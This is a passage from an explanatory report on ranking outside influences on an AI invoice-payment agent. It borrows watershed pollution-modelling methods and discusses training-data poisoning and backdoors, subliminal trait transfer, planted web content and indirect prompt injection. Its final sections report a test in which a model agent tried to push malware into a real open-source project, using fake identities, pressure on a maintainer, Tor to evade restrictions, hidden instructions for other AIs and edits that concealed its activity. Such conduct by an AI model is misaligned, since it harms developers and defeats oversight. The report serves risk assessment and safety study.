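| Sheh and Geappen's scheme | Who is behind the data, models, programs and infrastructure, including services in use at run time | How often each source fails, and what people do with the output |
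| AgentRiskBOM | An agent's tools, permissions, memory, approvals and logs | Where training data came from, and how often faults occur |

All of these methods depend on somebody declaring the right things, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge of theirs. The company should therefore check its inventory against what happens in practice. For a month, it could trace every change of bank details back through the logs and note everything the agent read beforehand. It should also look for changes in the supplier record that match no action by the agent, which would reveal details that staff entered by hand after a phone call.

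### Ranking by what arrives

Ranking the mapped sources by how much each one releases can mislead, because much of what a source releases may never reach the thing people want to protect. EPA's *The Importance of Clean Air to Clean Water in the Chesapeake Bay* (2015) estimates that in 2013 about 190 million pounds of nitrogen from nitrogen oxides fell on the bay's watershed, about 21 times the 9 million that fell directly on the bay and its surrounding waters. Yet by the estimates in the 2010 plan, airborne nitrogen that lands on the watershed supplies only about four times as much of the bay's load as airborne nitrogen that lands on the water. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of figures cover different years and forms of nitrogen, but the main reason for the difference is that plants take up a large part of what falls on land and some of it returns to the air.

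The US Geological Survey's SPARROW model estimates these losses for whole river basins. For each source, the logic is:

delivered load = amount released × share that reaches a stream × share that survives the journey downstream

The share that survives is the delivered share for the river part of the journey. It depends on how quickly the river removes nitrogen and how long the water takes to arrive:

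share that survives = e^(−k × t)

Here k is the rate of loss per day, t is the travel time in days and e is about 2.718. When a journey passes through several sizes of river, each size has its own k and t, and the model multiplies the resulting shares.

Alexander, Smith and Schwarz (2000), in *Effect of stream channel size on the delivery of nitrogen*, estimated nitrogen loss rates in streams statistically, because nobody can track every pound. They found the rates that best explained measurements from 374 monitoring stations across the United States, given the known sources, soils and streams. The loss rate was about 0.45 per day in small streams and 0.005 per day in the largest rivers. Shallow streams lose nitrogen faster because more of their water touches the bed, where microbes convert nitrogen to gas and particles settle.

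At these rates, about 26% of the nitrogen would remain after three days in a small stream, compared with about 90% after 20 days in a river the size of the Mississippi. Distance is therefore a poor guide to importance. Alexander and colleagues found that over 90% of the nitrogen exported from some watersheds on large rivers reached the Gulf of Mexico, even though they were more than 2,500 kilometres away. The share was far lower for some watersheds on small streams within a few hundred kilometres of the Gulf.

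The model's predictions were typically within 32% of the measured loads, and within 39% at 68 stations in the Chesapeake watershed whose data it had not used. That is accurate enough to distinguish a major source from a trivial one, but not to show which of two similar-sized sources is larger.

The ranking also depends on the endpoint. *Differences in Phosphorus and Nitrogen Delivery to The Gulf of Mexico* (published online in 2007) attributes 52% of the nitrogen that reaches the Gulf to corn and soybeans and 16% to the air. The largest source of phosphorus is animal manure on pasture and rangeland (37%), followed by corn and soybeans (25%). Reservoirs trap phosphorus, so a source below a dam matters more than the same source above it. Similarly, an assessor can't use a ranking of influences on wrong payments to rank influences on leaked bank details.

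Later versions of the model changed some of the results. USGS's *SPARROW nutrient modeling* describes an update with 2002 data that changed the ranking of areas only a little for nitrogen but more for phosphorus. Towns also mattered more in the update than in earlier models. Robertson and Saad (2021), in *Nitrogen and phosphorus sources and delivery from the Mississippi/Atchafalaya River Basin*, found that rocks and soil naturally supply about 23% of the basin's phosphorus, which made Kentucky and Tennessee larger sources than in previous estimates. Agriculture remained the most important source throughout.

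### The relative risk model

SPARROW needs years of measurements, which few AI assessors have. In 1997, Wayne Landis and Janet Wiegers proposed a method that needs much less data. They developed it for regions with many kinds of pollution and habitat, and an early use was in Port Valdez, the Alaskan fjord where tankers load oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

The assessor first identifies the endpoints, which are the things people want to protect, then maps the sources of harm and the habitats where harm could occur. Next, the assessor divides the map into smaller areas and draws a diagram of the routes from each source, through a habitat, to each endpoint. The assessor then ranks each source and habitat within each area, often as 0, 2, 4 or 6, according to its size or importance there.

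Two further numbers, called filters, show whether a route is complete. The exposure filter is 1 if the pollution can reach the habitat and 0 if it can't. The effect filter is 1 if it could harm the endpoint there and 0 if it couldn't. The calculation is then:

relative risk = source rank × habitat rank × exposure filter × effect filter

A source ranked 6 beside a habitat ranked 4 scores 24 (6 × 4) if the route between them is complete and 0 if it isn't, however large the source. The assessor adds the scores for each source, area or endpoint and tests how much the order depends on uncertain ranks. The assessor then uses the result to decide what to measure in the field, and those measurements can confirm or overturn the ranking.

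The filters are the most useful part for AI because they require the assessor to trace a complete route before giving a source any weight. The weakness is that ranks aren't quantities, so a source ranked 6 isn't necessarily three times as large as one ranked 2, and the scores can't be compared with a limit such as 8 wrong payments a month.

### The invoice agent's ranking

The invoice company can get closer to a quantity by using the same logic as SPARROW:

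wrong payments = exposures × fault rate × share that passes the checks

An exposure is one occasion on which a source could cause a fault, such as one email or one web lookup. The fault rate is the fraction of exposures that carry a fault. The delivered share is the fraction of faults that pass the checks and end in a wrong payment. All figures are illustrative.

| Source | Exposures a month | Fault rate | Faults a month | Share that passes the checks | Wrong payments a month |
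|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Verification service | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Suppliers' own agents | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| The model's own errors | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 12% | 1.2 |
| Web lookups | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 | 2% | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 60 | | 10.0 |

The verification service has the fewest faults, only 5 a month, but causes the second most harm because its answer comes late in the process, when few checks remain to catch a mistake. Web lookups produce three times as many faults but a tenth as many wrong payments, because the company has other ways to check what the agent finds. Halving the service's fault rate would prevent 1.5 wrong payments a month, while removing every web lookup fault would prevent 0.3.

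The company would make 10 wrong payments a month, 2 over its limit of 8. An assessor who examined only the model would find 1.2 of them, or 12%, and conclude that the company was well within the limit. Deciding how to divide the permitted 8 among the sources is a separate step.

The table has to count each wrong payment only once. If a fraudster emails false bank details and the verification service approves them, the payment could belong in either row. This table counts it under the service, so the email row covers only forged requests that succeed without a wrong approval. Any consistent rule would work, but the choice affects the ranking. Adding the rows also assumes that faults in one source don't make faults in another more likely to get through, which may be untrue.

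A low rank can also be misleading when it depends on a check. Web lookups rank last only because checks catch 98% of their faults. If the company dropped those checks to save time, web lookups could cause up to 15 wrong payments a month and would move to the top. The assessor should keep the fault and wrong-payment columns side by side and note which check accounts for the difference.

### When the rates are unknown

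A real company would know some of these numbers far better than others. It can count exposures from its logs. It can estimate the share that passes the checks by planting false details in a test copy of the system that can't move money and counting how many get through. Fault rates are the hardest to find because the faults usually start outside the company.

If the company has only rough impressions, it can score each factor as low, medium or high (say 2, 4 or 6 points), in the spirit of Landis and Wiegers, and multiply the three scores. With reasonable cut-offs, emails score 96 (high exposure, medium fault rate, medium share). The verification service, the suppliers' agents and the model all score 48, and web lookups score 32. This ranks the highest and lowest sources correctly but hides that the service causes twice as many wrong payments as the suppliers' agents. It also makes emails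 look three times as important as web lookups, when the estimated difference is more than thirteenfold. Rough scores are suitable for choosing what to investigate first, but not for declaring a source safe.

Ranges are better than single estimates where the company can give them. Suppose each fault rate could be three times higher or lower than the estimate. Emails would then cause between 1.3 and 12 wrong payments a month, the service between 1 and 9, and web lookups between 0.1 and 0.9. The company still couldn't tell whether emails or the service caused more wrong payments, but it could be confident that web lookups caused fewer than either.

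The US Geological Survey (USGS) had a similar experience when it ranked 818 watersheds in the Mississippi basin by how much nitrogen and phosphorus each delivered to the Gulf relative to its size. Environmental Protection's *USGS Modeling* (2009) reports that the ranking accounted for uncertainty in the estimates. For nitrogen, USGS could place only 11 watersheds in the top 150 with 90% certainty, but it could place 513 outside the top 150, which left 294 undecided. Managers could not get a definite list of the worst 150, but they could rule out well over half the watersheds.

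The next measurement should be the one most likely to change the ranking. For the invoice company, that is probably the verification service's fault rate, because so many of its faults get through. The company could send the service false pairs of suppliers and accounts and count the wrong approvals. To give an estimate of the rate in the table, the test would have to reflect the real mix of requests, because the service may wrongly approve few ordinary accounts but many prepared by a skilled fraudster. Even if the service made no mistakes in 1,000 representative checks, its true fault rate could still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate the service alone would cause 9 wrong payments a month, so the test result wouldn't justify ranking it lower.

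## Assessing training data and upstream models

The invoice company's ranking puts the model's own errors in a single row, but those errors can have different origins, and many would have been in the model before the company sent it any invoices. Developers train models on text that other people wrote, often add text that another model generated, and may start from a base model that a different company trained. A fault can enter at any of these stages. Once the model is in use, it may read new web pages each time it answers, and its provider may alter it or cut off access.

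### Faults that nobody planted

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests.

Training data can cause trouble without anyone attacking the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated for the media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in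 Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because outsiders can't retrain them. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state control, so this doesn't prove that state control is the cause. But Messing, one of the team, later repeated the main studies on newer models and found much the same pattern.

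Like runoff, outside influence through training data can't be stopped at a single point, because it comes from millions of documents. Whether it matters depends on the outcome being assessed. It could be serious for a service that answers questions about politics, but it has little bearing on whether an agent pays the right supplier.

### Poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, so that the model learns something the developer doesn't want. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

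Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models generally received proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

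The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

This result suggests that the reasoning behind a pollution limit does not apply to poisoned training data. A pound of nitrogen does less harm in a large bay than in a small one because more water dilutes it. If clean text diluted poisoned documents the same way, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. The effect was also not proportional to the number of documents. Halving the number from 500 to 250 still left every model with a backdoor, but cutting it to 100 prevented the backdoor. An introduced species is a closer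 comparison than a pollutant, because once enough animals arrive to breed, the size of the lake may not protect it.

A supplier's assurance that 99.99% of its training data came from trusted sources therefore gives an assessor only weak evidence that the model wasn't poisoned. For the largest models in this experiment, the remaining 0.01% could have included about 15,000 poisoned documents, roughly 60 times as many as the attack needed.

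Attackers can also poison a sound base model while a company is adapting it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so those contractors' staff are an outside influence.

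The study shows that the share of bad data is the wrong thing to measure, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model. The team trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and of little use to a thief. Anthropic cautions that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training, and earlier studies don't settle the question. In one of the team's smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

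### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often build smaller or cheaper models by distillation, in which they train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits from its teacher through data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it. The experimenter gives a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that refers to the trait, the experimenter trains a student on the numbers and then asks it to name its favourite animal. A control student learns from numbers that an ordinary model wrote. Cloud and colleagues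 found that students took on their teachers' preferences, and also harmful tendencies, from such data.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original experiments, the preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different ones, such as from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if two models start with the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in roughly the same direction as the teacher's moved, even when the outputs are only numbers.

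The replication confirmed the effect, but its size varied greatly between models. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, one Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. Ministral showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. So an assessor with the whole dataset might find nothing wrong with it.

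Later work found that models can pick up more than simple preferences in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A developer distilling its own model has these probabilities, but someone copying a hosted model may not.

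The condition about shared base models has also weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common and counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
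|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Same design, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These percentages show that using a different base model greatly reduces the effect but doesn't reliably remove it. They don't measure how often transfer happens in practice, because Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to find out whether it could happen at all. Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When the team replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

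Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small Pythia model by adjusting all the parameters. Until this is settled, an assessor should ask which models generated a supplier's training data as well as which base model the supplier started from.

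The supplier may not give a full answer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and this is only its side of the story. But if the accusation is true, a customer who asked them which other models they had used in training would probably not have been told about Claude.

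### Planted pages

False content can also reach a model after training, when it searches the web to answer a question. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's. They invented a concept that had never appeared online and used ordinary accounts to write about it on public platforms that the services often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the posts. Details that the team had planted as markers appeared in up to 65.7% of later answers.

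Platform choice mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a favoured platform had more influence than 20 on less favoured ones, and 40 posts on the team's own WordPress site received no citations in a week. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one service cited the firm's work within an hour.

An invented topic is the easiest case for an attacker, because no accurate page contradicts it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers a harder case, false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on such stories. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search results, though the AI summaries at the top of search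 pages did worse.

These results are consistent with each other if chatbots depend heavily on what other sources are available. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more mistakes where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Fact-checkers soon look into a false story about a famous monastery, but they probably won't check a false telephone number for a small supplier. The invoice agent's web lookups are closer to the supplier example.

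Models don't seem to compensate by judging sources well. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling them that a named news outlet had given a particular figure. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at giving more weight to reliable outlets. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that made their answers more accurate, but no better at judging the outlet. The most recent models tested were from the GPT-5 generation, so current ones may do better. Asking a model to rate the source before answering helped, and an assessor can easily try that.

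The remedy depends on when the fault occurs. If a model reads a false page while answering, removing the page or blocking the site should stop the problem. If the page has already entered the training data, removing it from the web does not change the existing model.

### When the provider changes or withdraws the model

A system built on a hosted model can start behaving differently even if the customer changes nothing. The provider can retrain the model, adjust its filters or rewrite its standing instructions, as xAI did with Grok. Some changes arrive inside products that nobody thinks of as AI. Sheh and Geappen imagine an update to a hospital tablet that adds AI predictions to its keyboard, so that staff who know the old keyboard don't notice that AI now influences what they enter in patients' records.

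Testing a system can itself prompt the provider to change it. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that its search summaries had got wrong, those questions stopped producing summaries, and Google said it had updated some of its answers too. These changes may help users, but anyone who repeats the same questions will now be testing a different system. A better score would show that the provider had dealt with those questions, but not necessarily with similar ones.

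When a company withdraws a service, researchers may be unable to repeat experiments that relied on it. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat Cloud and colleagues' main experiments on the original models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service those experiments used. They had to use other models, so any difference in results might come from the change of models.

When the Argentine firm Belo lost access to Claude in April 2026, Anthropic told it that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations, according to Business Today (2026). Access returned after 15 hours, and Tom's Hardware reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

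Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed this risk. An assessor can test for it by switching off the model in a copy of the system and seeing what stops, what queues up and what continues without a check. A company may want a second model ready for an outage. That model has its own training data and upstream models, so the assessor has to test it too. Otherwise, an outage will move the company's work to a model that nobody has examined.

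### What an assessor can do with the access available

An assessor usually has much less access than a developer, but can still do something at each level.

| What the assessor can do | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for provenance records | A supplier willing to answer | Declared datasets, base models and teacher models | Undeclared sources, or faults the supplier doesn't know about |
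| Test for known faults | Permission to send the model inputs | Whether a named fault appears, and how often | Backdoors with unknown triggers, or faults nobody has thought of |
| Compare versions | Both versions, or saved answers from the old one | Changes in behaviour on the test cases | Faults that both versions share, or changes outside the test cases |
| Fix a version | A provider that offers dated versions | Nothing by itself, but it prevents some changes | Changes to filters, search results or access |
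| Record an assumption | No access | Nothing, but it shows what the conclusion depends on | Any of the faults above |

Provenance records often lack detail. Sheh and Geappen note that only some model cards describe the training data. Suppliers may also keep their methods private. For example, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* points out that OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works. Yet Davis and colleagues warn that companies that build on a model may be responsible for failures they had little power to prevent.

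When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, an assessor can sometimes infer part of it. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed 3 to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. A completed phrase is good evidence that the model trained on that text or a copy of it, but models don't reproduce most of what they train on, so a failure to complete one is only weak evidence that the text was absent.

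Records become more useful once someone discovers a fault. Sheh and Geappen compare them to batch numbers on food, which let a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient and recall only the affected products. If a dataset or teacher model turns out to be faulty, a customer with good records can quickly find out whether its system is affected, rather than having to test everything or hope that it isn't.

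The records should cover the teacher's training data too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in the teacher's training documents. A test of the teacher's behaviour would not have revealed that difference.

Testing for known faults works well when the assessor knows what to look for, but it works badly against backdoors. In some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that looked similar to the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase could still miss the backdoor. Testing can also miss related faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences and found that students often became more likely to show both the teacher's traits and related ones. An assessor who suspects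 that a teacher favoured one supplier should check whether the student also favours similar suppliers.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more test cases than many companies would expect. Suppose a model makes 1 error in 1,000 cases and an update doubles that rate. With separate random samples, the assessor would need about 23,500 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same cases through both versions and examining every answer that differs is more efficient, though some answers will differ by chance. The company has to save the old version's answers in advance, because the provider may withdraw that version.

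Staying on a fixed version gives the company time to make this comparison before it switches, but any faults in that version remain, and the provider will probably retire it eventually. The company usually has to trust that the provider is running the version it names, so it is sensible to repeat a small set of test cases regularly, even when nothing is supposed to have changed.

Some questions can't be settled by any check, such as whether the invoice company's hosted model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase in an email. The company should record the absence of such a backdoor as an assumption, along with the model's version, what the provider said about the training data, and when it said so. It can also limit the damage if the assumption is wrong by requiring a person to confirm changes to bank details through a channel that doesn't involve the model.

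## Assessing tools and connected services

The invoice company's agent can pay a supplier only because the company has connected its model to tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, look up a record or release a payment. Whether an error in the model's text costs anyone money depends largely on those tools and what the company lets them do.

### How a tool call works

The software that runs an agent sends the model a list of tools along with the task. Each entry has a name, a short description and the inputs the tool needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the bank-check tool followed by an account number.

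The surrounding software reads the request and checks whether to allow it. It may run some tools automatically and hold others until a person approves. If the request passes, the software runs the tool using credentials the company has stored, such as a password or access key. It then adds the result as text to the model's existing input, and the model writes its next request or final answer. On a long job, this loop may repeat hundreds of times.

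A tool call can go wrong at one step even when the others work. The model may ask for the wrong account, the permission rule may be too loose, or the result may be false. A tool's credentials deserve more attention than its description. If a tool that runs database commands holds a key that can edit supplier records, the agent can edit them, even if its description covers only lookups.

### How tools change the risk

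Tools give a model powers it would not otherwise have. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence, but nothing can undo an email that an agent has already sent. They describe wrong inputs, such as the wrong recipient or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way that agents misuse tools, so harm can occur without an attacker.

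Dutta and Moharir's inventory format records what an agent may do. They found that seven of the 13 open-source agents they examined combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They treat this as a reason to review those agents first, but do not conclude that the agents are unsafe. A sample of 13 projects is too small to show how common the combination is among the agents that companies run.

Tools also bring in outside content. A web page or email that a tool fetches becomes part of the model's input, alongside the company's own instructions and the tool descriptions. Li and colleagues mention attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, in which the attacker supplies a malicious tool description or reply. A malicious description could therefore affect an agent that never uses the tool.

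Tools also depend on software that other people maintain. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public registry of Python packages, and compromised a security vendor. A human attacker could use the same route. Many companies install package updates automatically, so a stranger's code can start running on their machines without anyone there deciding to trust it.

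A company can reduce this risk by keeping each package at a set version and checking updates before installing them. Dutta and Moharir's format also records where each tool came from, when someone last reviewed it, and a hash of its description. A hash is a short string calculated from the text, and almost any change to the text produces a different one. Comparing hashes would show whether a tool's description had changed, but not whether the service behind it had changed while the description stayed the same.

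### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read during another task. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's account number. The attack can work because the model receives the invoice and the company's instructions as one text and may follow the attacker's instruction as if it came from the company.

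Li and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which agents built on GPT-4 were vulnerable 24 to 47% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so those figures say little about how well a current model resists. Even an up-to-date rate for the model would cover only one part of the calculation an assessor needs:

successful attacks = hostile items read × share the agent acts on × share the permissions allow × share nobody catches

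Suppose an agent reads 50 hostile emails a month and acts on 2% of them. It acts on an average of one a month, and the chance that it acts on at least one in any given month is about 64%. If every change of bank details needs approval from a person who catches nine in ten false ones, an average of 0.1 a month get through. If the company then adds a tool that can edit the supplier record without approval, the average could return to one. The success rate depends on the whole system, since the model is the same in all three cases.

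The calculation treats each email as a separate attempt with the same chance of success. This probably overstates how well the defence works, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it again. Defences can also stop an agent from doing its job. Li and colleagues found that many benchmarks measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that ignored every email could score very well on them. The company should therefore count the genuine requests that a defence blocks as well as the false ones.

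### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Hidden instructions influence a system from outside. In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, led to a system having a harmful influence on the outside world.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which simulate real networks. It asked agents to solve a security challenge in them, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. To measure the most the models could do, it had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

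Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they get from someone else. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious change and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. It also sent people messages and files designed to make them or their AI coding tools run harmful code, and it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

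When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

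A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

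AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. This can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

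Both organisations published further accounts in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine in 43 runs and notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

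*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, for AISI, 2026) examines whether the model had good grounds for treating its targets, which its written reasoning called "personas", as part of the exercise. Some of these grounds were plainly bad. For example, the model often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but had too little information about that training to be confident.

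AISI correctly cautions that its test conditions don't reflect how developers release these models to the public, but this is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 only to invited customers, without the safety classifiers built into its public model, Fable 5. An invited customer who gave the model open internet access would come fairly close to AISI's conditions.

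### The same model in different surroundings

AISI's follow-up experiments also show how much a safety result can depend on the software around a model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

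The team added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would hurt someone. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the team added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. An assessor relying on the model's answers would have expected it to stop much sooner than it did. The instruction that stopped most of the attacks was a few lines in a summary, which the surrounding software would produce in normal use.

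Li and colleagues warn that compaction, the routine summarizing of an agent's context, may also drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite a real case in which an agent then took destructive actions against its user's instructions. They also cite Hadeliya and colleagues (2026), who found that refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the input exceeded 100,000 tokens. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave during a long task.

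Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked in its written reasoning for the main explanation.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
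|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores don't support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles. In one Mythos 5 run, the obstacles included a blocked email route and a CAPTCHA that prevented it from opening a GitHub account. A company that gave GPT-5.5 a working email account and a GitHub login would remove such obstacles, so it couldn't rely on the zero. The reasons for stopping are only indicative, though, because many runs contained a mixture of them and a model's written reasoning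 may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Those models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested; Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The low scores may therefore reflect better behaviour or a greater ability to notice tests.

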